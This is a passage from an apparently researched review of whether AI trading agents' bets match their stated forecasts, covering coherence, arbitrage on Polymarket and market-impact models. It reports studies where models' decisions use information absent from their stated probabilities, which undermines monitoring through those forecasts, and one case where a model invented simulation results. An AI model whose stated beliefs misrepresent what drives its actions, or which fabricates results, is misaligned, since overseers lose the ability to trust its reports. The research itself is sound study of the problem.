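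In the betting experiment, a model's calibration also did not reliably predict how consistent its bets were. The correlation ranged from −0.46 to 0.25, depending on the goal and the belief measure. With only seven models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant, so these results do not show a link in either direction.

### Newer models act more like traders with one belief

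In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) allow for any single answer being a noisy measure of what a model believes. They asked nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, for 16 different outputs about each case and tested whether one hidden number could predict them all.

The study used 500 cases in each of three domains. The models had to judge whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result. Three of the outputs were probability judgements, and the other 13 were yes-or-no decisions.

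Twelve of those decisions came in four matched sets of three. In one version, the model should act if the probability is at least 20%. In another, missing a real case is four times as bad as a false alarm. In the third, the model can accept a bet that gains four points if the event happens and loses one if it does not. Anyone who maximises the expected result would make the same choice in all three, because the second and third versions also break even at 1 / (4 + 1), or 20%. Smolin and Wilder repeated this for break-even points of 5%, 10% and 33.3%.

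They then estimated the hidden belief z for each case, along with a curve for each type of decision:

log odds of acting = α + β × log(z / (1 − z))

The curve must slope upwards, so a higher belief z always makes action more likely. If β is large, the model switches abruptly from refusing to acting, and if β is small, its choices are noisy. The model's actual threshold is the value of z at which it is equally likely to act or refuse, which is where log(z / (1 − z)) equals −α / β. If a model should accept a bet at 20% but its threshold is 35%, it turns down good bets.

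For the most capable models, the belief that Smolin and Wilder estimated from one group of outputs ranked cases in the other group correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A single stated probability from these models did over 90% as well as an estimate that used all the other answers. This supports monitoring an agent through its stated forecasts, at least if the agent runs on a strong model.

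Predictable choices can still be wrong, since the curve would fit a model that always required a probability of 35% to accept a bet worth taking at 20%. The thresholds are therefore the better test for mismatch. GPT-5.6 Terra's thresholds were close to those in the instructions however the researchers framed the choice. Weaker models' thresholds changed with the framing, and were often higher for accepting a bet than for an equivalent decision worded differently. Smolin and Wilder note that this could be risk aversion. Whatever the cause, an agent built on such a model would trade less often than its forecasts justified.

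These bets also partly test whether models confuse a likely outcome with an underpriced one. A model that believes an event has a 25% chance should accept a bet that breaks even at 10%, although the event will probably not happen. GPT-5.6 Terra came close to betting this way. But no bet broke even above 33.3%, so the experiment did not test the opposite case, in which a model should refuse to back a favourite at 80 cents because its true chance is only 70%. The models also never saw a market price or chose how much to stake.

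### Information that the forecast leaves out

An agent can choose well and still give a misleading account of its belief. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) developed two tests for this that do not require knowing the agent's goal.

Their main test checks whether decisions contain information that the stated probability does not. If a model states a 20% chance of disease for each patient in a group, and those it then diagnoses as ill are ill more often than the rest, the model used information that it left out of the 20%. The same test would work on a trading agent. Among bets with the same forecast and the same price, the side the agent takes should not help predict the outcome.

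The other test checks whether, as the model's stated probability of an event rises, the model moves towards actions that pay off if the event happens. Yamin and colleagues prove that a set of choices passes both tests if and only if it could have come from a roughly rational agent who really held the stated beliefs.

The researchers tried this on GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek-R1, and Llama 4 Scout, using four medical diagnosis tasks and asking for the probability and the decision in separate conversations. All 16 combinations of model and task failed the information test. To see how much this mattered, the researchers predicted each patient's condition from the stated probability alone, then from the probability and the decision together. Adding the decision cut the prediction error by an average of about 5% for DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 with high reasoning, 6% for GPT-5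 with minimal reasoning, and 15% for Llama.

The gaps are small on average for the strongest models, as Yamin and colleagues say, but not on every task. On heart disease, the improvement was 10% for GPT-5 with high reasoning, 18% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 22% for DeepSeek-R1. A developer who checked an agent on one kind of question could easily misjudge how it behaves on another.

The models did better on direction. Only Llama, on the fever task, clearly moved the wrong way as its stated probability rose. Nine of the other combinations clearly moved the right way, and six were inconclusive. This is more reassuring than Pal and colleagues' reversed bets, but the test is also easier to pass. Because it allows for any goal the model might have, it cannot detect a model that moves in the right direction but acts at the wrong threshold or stakes the wrong amount.

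### Whether stake size shows confidence

A trader also shows its confidence by how much it bets. In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, Todasco (2025) gave three models a fictional currency and asked them to bet on whether six other models would answer maths and logic questions correctly. Each bettor started with 1,000,000 coins and could stake up to 100,000 on a prediction, at even odds.

| Coins staked | Bets | Correct |
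|---|---|---|
| 1–1,000 | 871 | 73.9% |
| 1,001–10,000 | 2,249 | 76.0% |
| 10,001–40,000 | 2,110 | 89.1% |
| More than 40,000 | 170 | 98.8% |

The larger bets did clearly better, so stake size was informative. The amounts still did not fit the stated goal of finishing with as many coins as possible. A model that took this goal literally would stake the maximum on its surest predictions until it ran out of coins. No model lost coins in any round, so each had enough for at least ten such bets in every round, or 360 across the whole experiment. Together they made only 170 bets above 40,000 coins. Some caution may be sensible, although Todasco did not ask the models for it.

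This pilot cannot show whether the bets matched the models' beliefs, because Todasco did not collect a stated probability for each bet. Even odds also made the task easier than trading, because when both sides cost 50 cents, the more likely outcome is always the better bet and ignoring prices causes no errors.

### Refusing a bad bet

Good traders often do nothing, and some recent models seem bad at this. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, let models answer or skip exam questions. A correct answer earned one point, a skipped question earned nothing, and a wrong answer cost a penalty λ that ranged from 0.1 to 100 points. Answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is at least

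λ / (1 + λ)

so a penalty of 10 requires about 91% confidence. The models almost never skipped, however large the penalty. Telling them to use their confidence to decide made no real difference.

The researchers then replaced the models' choices with a fixed rule that applied this formula to each model's stated confidence. These are some of the results on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge. They are averaged over penalties of 10 and above and scaled to make the penalties comparable.

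| Model | Average stated confidence | Choices consistent with it | Score from own choices | Score with fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 40% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | 26% | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | 19% | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning mode | 76% | 12% | −0.610 | −0.033 |

These failures are hard to reconcile with Smolin and Wilder's results. Part of the explanation may be that GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash are less capable than GPT-5.6 Terra. The tasks also differ, and because developers train models to answer questions, models may be less likely to leave an exam question blank than to decline a bet on a patient's kidney disease. If so, these failures are weaker evidence about trading than they seem, though an agent instructed to trade could have a similar bias towards placing an order.

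The fixed rule helped every model in the table, and anyone who builds a trading agent can use the same approach. If ordinary code compares the forecast with the price and calculates the stake, the bet will always match the forecast. Even with the rule, all four models scored below zero, which is what a program would have scored by skipping every question. The models were so overconfident that they lost points even when their choices were consistent with their forecasts.

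Overconfidence of this kind is common. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* found that every model tested was overconfident when predicting its own success, although most could tell easier tasks from harder ones. In a market, overconfidence can turn a real advantage into a loss. If an event has a 60% chance, the price is 50 cents and the agent forecasts 80%, an agent using the Kelly formula would stake 60% of its money when the right amount is 20%. Over a long series of such bets, its wealth would shrink by about 8% per bet, even though every bet was on the correct side and followed exactly from its forecast.

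### Which models still show the mismatch

The evidence of a mismatch between forecasts and bets is strongest for GPT-4o, the Gemini 2.5 models and the small open models in the Metaculus experiment, although the design leaves the cause uncertain. Among newer models, Llama 4 Scout's decisions reflect a good deal of information that is missing from its stated probabilities, and GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash go ahead even when their own confidence is too low to justify it. GPT-5.6 Terra shows little mismatch in Smolin and Wilder's tests. It is reasonable to expect the same of other models at that level, but a developer should still check, because the heart disease results show that the mismatch can vary greatly by task.

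None of the newer experiments took place in a live market, where an agent trades the same contract repeatedly and has to manage its existing position. Small changes in its forecast matter more there. Smolin and Wilder had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about the same case several times before giving a probability. About half of the variation in their answers for a given case came from differences in the line of reasoning they followed. Suppose an agent's forecast moves between 55% and 65% for this reason, while the market bids 59 cents for Yes and asks 61. The agent buys at 61 cents when its forecast is high and sells at 59 when it is low. It loses two cents each time it buys and sells a contract, even though every order agrees with its forecast at that moment.

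*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* reports that several leading models became more overconfident as they worked through tasks with many steps. An agent's past trades could also influence its next one, for example if it defends a losing position instead of looking at the evidence again. Profits in a trading benchmark would not show whether a loss came from a bad forecast or from a bet that did not follow from the forecast. To distinguish the two, a developer would need to record the agent's forecast, the available price and its existing position immediately before each order, and compare the order with what those figures imply.

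## Forecasts that contradict one another

An AI agent can lose money even if every bet follows from its forecasts, because the forecasts can contradict each other. Suppose exactly one of two candidates must win a race, and an agent that considers each contract separately gives the first candidate a 60% chance and the second 50%. If the contracts cost 55 and 47 cents, both look underpriced, so the agent buys both. It has then paid $1.02 for a pair that will pay exactly $1.

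Language models often contradict themselves in this way when they answer related questions in separate conversations. The size of the contradictions varies about a hundredfold between models, and for the most coherent model they are usually too small to exploit. Traders who exploit contradictory prices make them consistent again, but they can do so without knowing which price was wrong.

### Measuring contradictions with a Dutch book

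A set of forecasts is coherent if together they obey the rules of probability. The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that forecasts are coherent if and only if nobody can make a Dutch book against them, meaning a set of bets at the forecaster's own probabilities that wins money whatever happens. A trader could make a Dutch book against the agent above by selling it one contract for 60 cents and the other for 50 cents, collecting $1.10, and later paying out $1.

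Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, use this theorem to measure how incoherent a model is. They treat its forecasts as prices and calculate the largest profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against them. Let p_i be the model's probability for event i. Let M_ij be 1 if event i happens under outcome j and 0 if it does not. The trader chooses a stake b_i for each event, positive to bet on it and negative to bet against it, and solves

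maximise over b: min over j of Σ b_i (M_ij − p_i), subject to Σ |b_i| ≤ 1

The sum is the trader's total profit under outcome j, and the minimum is the profit under the outcome that is worst for the trader. The limit on the stakes keeps the profit finite. This is a linear programme, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve easily. If the answer is zero, the forecasts are coherent.

In one example, a model forecast a stock's next daily return, measured in standard deviations. It gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to a return between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to a return between −1 and 1. The first two probabilities should add up to the third, but they add up to only 0.7833. At those prices, a trader buys a third of a contract on each of the two smaller ranges for 26.11 cents in total and sells a third of a contract on the full range for 27.22 cents. If the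 return lands in either smaller range, the winning contract covers what the trader owes on the full range. If it lands in neither, nobody owes anything. The trader keeps 1.11 cents in every case, or 0.0111 per unit staked.

The same number measures how far the forecasts are from being coherent. Raising both parts by 0.0111 and lowering the whole by 0.0111 removes the contradiction, and no set of smaller changes would. Andrews and Sarkar prove that this holds for any set of forecasts, so if the profit is 0.01, at least one forecast must move by a full percentage point to make the forecasts coherent.

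### How much current models contradict themselves

Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 100 stock-days (a stock paired with a date) from late 2025. The models saw the stock's previous 60 daily returns but not its name. They forecast 14 overlapping events about the next day's return, each in a separate session, as if different users had asked.

The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Rounding could account for at most 0.00005. Brier scores varied much less, from 0.197 to 0.216. The more coherent models also tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.91 between the two rankings. Daily stock returns are very hard to predict, which limits how much models can differ in accuracy. The gap in accuracy might be wider on political or economic questions.

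A profit of 0.199 means that some forecasts are off by at least 20 percentage points, enough to lose money in almost any market. A profit of 0.002 is a fifth of a cent on a one-dollar contract, which a one-cent gap between the bid and the ask would wipe out. But individual cases can be much worse than the average, and even for GPT-OSS-120B, the profit was at least 0.01 on six of the 100 stock-days.

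The researchers tested only GPT-OSS-120B to find out what makes incoherence worse. One cause was questions that link several events, such as whether two stocks will both fall. Adding linked questions about two stocks raised the guaranteed profit by 0.0024, more than the model's original average. Some increase is expected, because more events give the trader more ways to bet. But tightly linked events also produced higher profits than loosely linked ones for the same number of questions.

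The prompt also affected how coherent the forecasts were. Telling the model how often past returns had fallen in each range made its forecasts more coherent, while adding a news headline about the company made them much less coherent. Most of the irrelevant remarks tested also reduced coherence, including one about the user having had coffee, and some made incoherence about ten times worse. One of the most damaging was a remark that the user's gut feeling was "around 70%". If a model moves its forecasts for both an event and its opposite towards 70%, the two will add up to more than 100%.

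Asking the same question repeatedly and averaging the answers reduced incoherence only slightly, because 95% of the model's answers were identical across five runs. Asking all 14 questions in one prompt removed nearly all of it.

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) found much the same with questions about politics, economics and other events. When questioned in separate conversations, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 and the older Qwen 2.5 contradicted themselves in more than half of the scenarios for almost every rule of probability tested. Within one conversation, Gemini did so in 10% of scenarios and Gemma in one out of 30. Each rule was tested on only ten scenarios, but the difference is large. Developers can therefore avoid many contradictions by having the agent forecast linked contracts together, if they know which contracts are linked.

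### Why coherent forecasts can still be wrong

The earlier *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tested models' forecasts against ten rules of probability. For example, the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%, and two wordings of the same question must get the same answer. Another rule covers conditional forecasts. If a candidate has a 50% chance of being nominated and a 60% chance of winning once nominated, the chance of both must be 30%.

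"Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters" measures each contradiction by the profit a trader could guarantee against a market maker that uses the logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR) with liquidity parameter b = 1. Forecasts of 0.5 for an event and 0.6 for its opposite give a profit of about 0.01, the threshold for failing a check. On questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, failed 58% of the checks that compared its forecasts for an event and its opposite, and 56% of those that compared its forecasts for different wordings of the same question.

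Coherence sometimes predicted accuracy well. Across models, violations of the conditional rule had a correlation of 0.92 with Brier scores on questions from the forecasting sites and 0.71 on questions written from news articles. For the rule about opposites, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36. A forecaster can satisfy that rule without knowing anything by answering 50% to every question.

Paleka and colleagues also tried to make GPT-4o mini more accurate by making it more coherent. Their program generated related questions, collected the model's forecasts and replaced those forecasts with the coherent ones that a trader would use to bet against them. The new forecasts did better on the rules that the program enforced, but they were not reliably more accurate.

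Making the forecasts coherent guarantees only a small gain in accuracy. The nearest coherent forecasts to 0.60 and 0.50 are 0.55 and 0.45. If the first candidate wins, the sum of the squared errors falls from 0.410 to 0.405, and if the second wins, it falls from 0.610 to 0.605. The improvement is 0.005 either way, so it is the same whether the first candidate's true chance is 55% or 5%. One of the two forecasts also gets worse. If the first candidate wins, for example, 0.55 was a worse forecast for that candidate than 0.60.

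*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of repairing forecasts that GPT-5.1 made using web search. Negative numbers are improvements.

| Repair | Change in Brier score | Change in violations of the adding-up rules |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained to use the reasoning behind each forecast | −9.3% | −86% |
| Average of ten forecasts per question | −6.6% | −42% |
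| Nearest coherent forecasts | −2.8% | −100% |
| Language model without special training | +4.0% | −100% |

Two of the methods removed every contradiction, but one of them made the forecasts less accurate. The best method left some contradictions but used the reasoning behind each forecast, which can show which of two conflicting forecasts has better evidence. When Yuan and colleagues withheld that reasoning, the improvement shrank from 9.3% to 2.7%, about the same as the improvement from replacing the forecasts with the nearest coherent ones.

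### Contradictions over time

Forecasts can also be incoherent over time, if an agent changes its mind by the wrong amount when news arrives. Bayes' rule gives the right amount:

new odds = old odds × P(news if Yes) / P(news if No)

Suppose an agent gives a bill a 40% chance of passing, or odds of 2 to 3. A committee then approves it. The agent thinks committees approve 90% of bills that go on to pass and 45% of bills that fail, so the approval doubles the odds to 4 to 3, and the new forecast should be 57%.

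Pal and colleagues tested this with medical records, using the same seven models as in their betting experiment. Each model estimated a patient's chance of diabetes from some of the patient's measurements, then saw the rest and estimated it again. The researchers also asked each model how likely the new measurements would be with and without diabetes, and used Bayes' rule to calculate what its second estimate should have been given its other answers. The average squared gap between the actual and calculated estimates was 0.06 for Llama and between 0.11 and 0.25 for the others, where 0.25 corresponds to about 50 percentage points. For every model except GPT-4o, the second estimate predicted the diagnosis less well than the first, despite the additional measurements.

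This is weaker evidence about trading agents than it looks, because it relies on the poorly calibrated logit measure and an agent that can reason before it answers may do much better.

Filbry and colleagues found that reasoning makes a large difference to how well models update on evidence. Their models had to identify a fictional protein from up to six experiments, given the exact probability of each result. Without reasoning, every model's final probability for the right answer was at least 30 percentage points lower than that of a program that followed Bayes' rule. With reasoning turned on, Gemma 4 31B matched the program. In a harder version that required a simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro made up the results. Once it could run code, it wrote a working simulation and came close to the correct answers.

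Newer models can apply Bayes' rule, but news stories don't supply the exact probabilities it requires. When a committee votes on a bill, for example, an agent has to estimate how likely that vote would have been if the bill were going to fail. If the estimate is wrong, the new forecast will be wrong even if the agent applies the rule correctly. Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, found that models' informal ways of updating often gave better results than exact calculations from the models' own probabilities, and concluded that those probabilities described the world poorly. Jiang and Efroni (2026), in *BayesBench*, tested seven smaller models and found that the larger ones were better at working out a hidden quantity from evidence, but this did not reliably improve their predictions.

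An agent can lose money by updating badly even if its forecasts never contradict one another at any one moment. The test in *Martingale Score* (2025) is whether a forecaster's revisions average zero from any starting forecast. A rational forecaster's should, because a forecaster who expects to revise upwards should already have done so. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) reports that reasoning models overreacted to new data when choosing experiments. If a trading agent did the same, it might raise its forecast from 50% to 80% on news that justified only 65%. Other traders could then sell it contracts at up to 80 cents and buy them back for less once it had corrected itself.

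### What arbitrage does to linked prices

In the earlier two-candidate race, an incoherent agent might push the prices to 0.60 and 0.50. If each contract trades in its own LMSR market with b = 100, an arbitrageur can then sell about 20 Yes contracts in each market, which lowers the prices to 0.55 and 0.45. The arbitrageur collects $21.29 and will owe $20.27 whoever wins, for a certain profit of $1.02.

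The prices are now coherent, but the arbitrageur didn't need any opinion about the race to make them so. If the first candidate's true chance is 30%, that contract is still 25 cents too expensive. The second contract should then cost 70 cents, and the arbitrage has moved its price further from that, from 50 cents to 45.

Arbitrage improves accuracy more when the better-informed market is also the deeper one. Suppose the true chances are even, the second contract trades at an accurate 0.50 in a market with b = 1,000, and the agent has pushed the first contract to 0.60. Arbitrage then brings the prices to about 0.51 and 0.49. Most of the correction happens in the shallow market, where the error was. If the agent had instead distorted the deep market, arbitrage would have spread the error to the shallow one.

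### Arbitrage on Polymarket

*Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (Saguillo, Kiffer and Suarez-Tangil, 2025) estimates that traders made $39.6 million from arbitrage in Polymarket contracts that settled between April 2024 and April 2025. About $10.6 million came from trading Yes and No on the same question at prices that did not add up to a dollar. Another $29 million came from questions with several possible answers, such as which candidate would win a nomination. Only about $95,000 came from separate but logically linked markets, such as one on who would win an election and another on the winning margin.

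The $40 million figure is probably much too high as an estimate of risk-free profit. Saguillo and colleagues grouped a user's trades over roughly an hour, so someone who bought Yes at 40 cents, waited half an hour and then bought No at 50 cents would count as an arbitrageur, although the price could have moved the other way in between. They also counted traders who left out unlikely answers.

Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (2026), in *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*, used stricter rules and found only $291,424 in arbitrage profit for the same period. They counted a profit only if the trader bought contracts on every answer within ten minutes, or used Polymarket's conversion tool within about ten seconds of buying. The tool turns No contracts on several answers into cash and Yes contracts on the remaining answers. Gebele and colleagues left out trades in Yes and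 No on the same question because Polymarket treats these as two views of one order book. They found only 20 isolated mismatches between the two views in a week of data. Their rules would miss slower arbitrage, but their figure is the better estimate of profit that traders could lock in.

In sampled hours from April and May 2026, Gebele and colleagues timed 624 episodes in which linked prices contradicted one another, and 366 lasted at least 50 minutes. Nearly all were of a kind that the conversion tool cannot fix, so an arbitrageur would have to tie up money until the contracts settled. Most of the shorter episodes ended within seconds.

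Arbitrage between separate markets is rarer and harder to carry out. *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets* (2026) examined pairs of bets in which at least one must pay, such as one on the favourite to win and another on the underdog to lose by one point or win. It found 290 usable opportunities in 8.59 million market snapshots, mostly in the last minutes of games, with a median return of about 1%. Few contracts were available at those prices, so only small traders could benefit.

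An AI agent could look for logical links between markets that people have missed, but it might also infer some that don't exist. Saguillo and colleagues had a language model search 46,360 pairs of markets about the 2024 US election. An automatic check left 374 pairs, and the researchers, checking these by hand, confirmed only 13. Many of the others were related but not logically linked, such as winning a swing state and winning the presidency. An agent that treated such a pair as a sure profit would be making a risky bet. The model was small and dated from early 2025, so current models would probably make fewer of these mistakes.

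Saguillo and colleagues list the most successful accounts, the top one of which made $2 million, but they do not identify the people or programs on the losing side of these trades. Prices can also contradict one another when each trader's forecasts are coherent. If one person bids 60 cents for the first candidate and another bids 50 cents for the second, each may have coherent forecasts, and an arbitrageur can still profit by selling to both. The records therefore show that linked prices often contradict one another, but not that AI agents were the cause.

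## What mistaken trades do to a price

Mistaken trades distort a price most when they are in the same direction. If some AI agents wrongly buy Yes and about as many wrongly buy No, their errors mostly cancel, and the money they lose gives better-informed traders a reason to take part. If most of them wrongly buy Yes, the price rises above what the evidence supports. Traders with better forecasts can push it back down, but they often have good reasons to stop before fully correcting it.

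### Random mistakes

*Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (Kyle, 1985) introduced the standard model of how orders move prices. The model has one informed trader, a group of noise traders who buy and sell at random, and market makers who set the price. The informed trader knows what the contract is worth, v. In a prediction market, v is best read as the probability that the trader's information supports, such as 60 cents for a 60% chance. Everyone else knows only that v follows a normal distribution around the starting price p₀, with variance Σ.

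The noise traders' orders add up to u contracts, which averages zero and has a standard deviation of σ. The informed trader picks an order of x contracts without seeing u. The market makers see only the total, x + u, and set the price to their best estimate of v given that total:

p = p₀ + λ(x + u)

Here λ is the price impact of one contract.

The informed trader's expected profit is (v − p₀ − λx)x, which is highest when x = (v − p₀) / 2λ. This order moves the price halfway from p₀ to v on average. A bigger order would raise the cost of every contract in it by more than the extra contracts were worth. The market makers know that the informed trader behaves this way, so they can work out how much information a typical order contains. Only one price impact is consistent with both sides' reasoning:

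λ = √Σ / (2σ)

Suppose p₀ is 50 cents, √Σ is 10 cents and σ is 1,000 contracts. Each contract then moves the price by 0.005 cents, so 1,000 contracts move it by five cents. If the informed trader knows the event has a 60% chance, it buys 1,000 contracts. The price then averages 55 cents, and random orders typically move it about five cents either way. If the noise doubles, the price impact halves and the informed trader buys 2,000 contracts, so the price still averages 55 cents and random orders still move it by about five cents.

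So learning the price halves the prior variance of v, however much noise there is. In the example, the market's uncertainty about v falls from a standard deviation of 10 cents to about seven. More noise hides the informed trader's orders better and raises their average profit from $50 to $100, but it doesn't make the price less accurate. If trading is continuous instead of in one round, the price reflects all of the informed trader's information by the end.

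Kyle's model is close to a best case for mistaken trades. The informed trader has unlimited money and does not mind risk, so it can match any increase in noise with a bigger order. Kyle notes that the result would disappear if the informed trader were risk averse. The market makers also know how much noise to expect and correctly assume that it averages zero.

### Mistakes that lean one way

Suppose the noise traders' orders average m contracts instead of zero, perhaps because many agents overrate the same candidate, while the market makers still assume an average of zero. If the informed trader is also unaware of this bias, it places the same order as before, and the price is too high by λm on average.

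If the informed trader knows m, its expected profit becomes (v − p₀ − λm − λx)x, and its best order is

x = (v − p₀) / 2λ − m / 2

An informed trader who knows about the lean cancels only half of it, so the price is still too high by λm / 2. With the numbers above, a lean of 1,000 contracts produces an error of five cents if nobody knows about it and 2.5 cents if the informed trader does. Cancelling the rest would make the price more accurate but reduce the trader's profit.

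Competition among informed traders reduces the error. If n traders all know v and m, and the price impact stays the same, the remaining error is λm / (n + 1). Nine such traders would reduce the five-cent error to half a cent.

The market makers could remove the error entirely by learning m and subtracting it from the orders they see. Smaller leans take longer to learn. In the example, total orders vary from one market to the next with a standard deviation of about 1,400 contracts. A lean of 1,000 contracts would be two standard errors from zero after about eight markets. A lean of 200, which moves the price by one cent, would take about 200 markets to get that far. An update to a widely used language model could change the lean, and the market makers would then have to learn it again.

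Polymarket's prices contain small errors of this kind. *Polymarket-v1 Database* (Qin and Yang, 2026) examines the platform's trades from November 2022 to April 2026. Contracts bought at 80 to 90 cents paid out on average about one cent more than they cost, while those bought for less than 30 cents paid out 0.2 to 0.3 cents less. The same pattern appears in horse racing, where bettors pay too much for long shots. The errors may persist because correcting them earns so little. The median effective spread in 2026 was about 0.8 cents, which would absorb most of the profit from buying underpriced favourites.

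Qin and Yang also compared the Brier scores of 1,019 markets with a measure of how one-sided their orders were. Markets with more one-sided orders had less accurate prices. Researchers usually treat one-sided trading as a sign of informed traders, who should make prices more accurate. Mistaken traders buying the same side would also make orders one-sided, and would fit the result better. The evidence is weak, though, because the measure was available for only three of eight market categories and varied little within them.

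Agents that react to prices can also turn a random mistake into a bias in one direction. If one mistaken purchase raises the price and other agents treat the rise as good news, they buy too. In *A Continuous-Time Kyle Model with Price-Responsive Traders*, Noh (2026) adds traders who follow price movements and traders who bet against them. When these traders react weakly, the market behaves much as in Kyle's model, because the market makers can estimate how much of the trading is a reaction to earlier prices. When they react strongly, small shocks can grow and the model may have more than one equilibrium. Noh's traders follow fixed rules that the market makers know. Real market makers would have to work out how AI agents respond to price changes, so these problems may appear at weaker reactions than in the model.

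### Good forecasts on the wrong side

Agents with accurate forecasts can still add little information if they often bet on the wrong side. As an invented example, suppose 100 agents all correctly forecast that Yes is underpriced. Each trades ten contracts and picks the right side with probability s. Their average net purchase of Yes is

1,000 × s − 1,000 × (1 − s) = 1,000 × (2s − 1)

The fraction of their signal that reaches the price is 2s − 1. At 79%, the highest match rate in Pal and colleagues' Metaculus experiment, this factor is 0.58, so the agents buy a net 580 contracts. With the price impact from the earlier example, they raise the price by 2.9 cents instead of five. At 50% the factor is zero, so their trading adds no information to the price, however good the forecasts are. Below 50% the agents push the price away from their own forecasts.

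Market makers who knew the error rate could recover some of the lost information by moving the price further for each contract. They could not recover all of it, because the same random orders would obscure a weaker signal. If the agents' order sizes stayed the same in Kyle's model and the market makers adjusted correctly, the price would reveal about 25% of the prior variance instead of 50%. Agents that were right 21% of the time would be as informative as agents that were right 79% of the time, because the market makers could lower the price after net buying and raise it after net selling.

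The logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR) makes no such adjustment, so other traders have to correct the mistake.

These averages also don't show how much the agents' errors overlap. If each agent errs independently, their net purchase will usually be within about 80 contracts of 580. If they all err together, they buy 1,000 Yes contracts 79% of the time and 1,000 No contracts the rest. The average is the same in both cases, but in the second, the agents push the price strongly in the wrong direction in about one market in five.

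### The reward for correcting a mistake

Traders will correct a price only if doing so pays better than doing nothing. In another invented example, the price of Yes and its true probability are both 0.70 in an LMSR market with b = 100. An agent buys 50 No contracts by mistake, which pushes the price of Yes down to 0.586. The agent pays $17.78 for contracts worth $15 on average.

Another trader can now buy 50 Yes contracts for $32.22, which returns the price to 0.70. Those contracts are worth $35 on average, so the second trader's expected profit is $2.78, the same as the mistaken agent's expected loss. But there is a 30% chance that the event won't happen and the second trader will lose the whole $32.22.

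Halving an error cuts the reward for correcting it to roughly a quarter, because there are fewer contracts to buy and less profit on each. If research, fees and computing cost one dollar, a trader in this market would not correct errors of up to six or seven cents. In a market with b = 1,000, the same 50 mistaken contracts would move the price only to 0.689, and correcting it would earn about 26 cents. Each mistake therefore distorts the price less in a deep market, although many mistakes in the same direction could still add up to a large error. Correcting a fall to 0.586 in the deeper market would earn $27.80.

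Grossman and Stiglitz (1980) explain in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* why some error has to remain in prices when information is costly. If prices reflected everything that research could reveal, traders could not earn back the cost of research and would stop doing it. Prices must therefore be wrong often enough to cover the cost of the research that keeps them roughly right.

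Random mistakes can help pay for traders' research. In the Kyle example, an informed trader expects to earn $50. If research costs $80, nobody does it, and the price stays at 50 cents whatever the facts are. If noise trading rises from 1,000 to 1,600 contracts, the expected profit rises to $80, which covers the research. Agents that trade at random by mistake could therefore make the price more accurate, at their owners' expense. An LMSR market doesn't need these mistakes, as Galanis notes, because its sponsor's money can reward informed traders.

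AI could also lower the cost of research. If an agent can produce a good forecast for a dollar, it can profitably correct prices in markets where the potential gains would never cover a human analyst's pay. This would improve accuracy most in small markets, provided the forecasts contain information that prices don't already reflect.

### Spreads that protect an error

On an order book, a trader also has to pay the spread between the bid and the ask. *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market* (Glosten and Milgrom, 1985) shows that informed traders create a spread even if the market maker earns no profit. The market maker loses money whenever it trades with someone who knows more, and has to recover those losses from everyone else.

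*Dynamic Adverse Selection and Liquidity* (2022) describes the basic version, in which traders arrive at random and a fraction ρ of them have information. Suppose an event has even odds, the informed traders know whether it will happen, and the others are equally likely to buy Yes or No. A purchase of Yes is then slightly more likely if the event is going to happen. To break even, the market maker must set

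ask = (1 + ρ) / 2 and bid = (1 − ρ) / 2

If 5% of traders are informed, the ask is 52.5 cents and the bid is 47.5. A trader who has worked out that the event has a 52% chance cannot profit by buying or selling at these prices, so it does not trade, and the price never reflects what it knows.

More noise traders make ρ smaller and narrow the spread, so smaller corrections become profitable. The reverse may have happened on Polymarket in early 2026, when it introduced fees for traders who accept an existing offer. Qin and Yang estimate that spreads widened by about 0.8 cents in their main group of markets. They suggest that noise traders left, which made the remaining orders riskier for market makers. They warn that some of their estimates are implausibly precise. Order flow was also changing before the fees began, so it is less certain that noise traders left than that spreads widened.

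A lean among the uninformed traders can do much more damage in this model than in Kyle's. Suppose the event is not going to happen. The informed 5% of traders always buy No, but 60% of the uninformed traders buy Yes, so purchases of Yes make up 57% of all orders. If the market maker assumes that uninformed traders split evenly, it would expect that share to be only 52.5% even if the event were certain to happen. It treats each purchase of Yes as evidence that the event will happen, so the price climbs towards a dollar. The same thing happens whenever more than about 53% of the uninformed traders buy Yes.

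A real market has two safeguards that this example lacks. Informed traders can buy more No as the price of Yes rises, and a sensible market maker would notice that 57% fits neither of the cases it considered possible. The first safeguard is weaker if informed traders have little money or if the exchange limits how much each can stake.

### Why informed traders stop short

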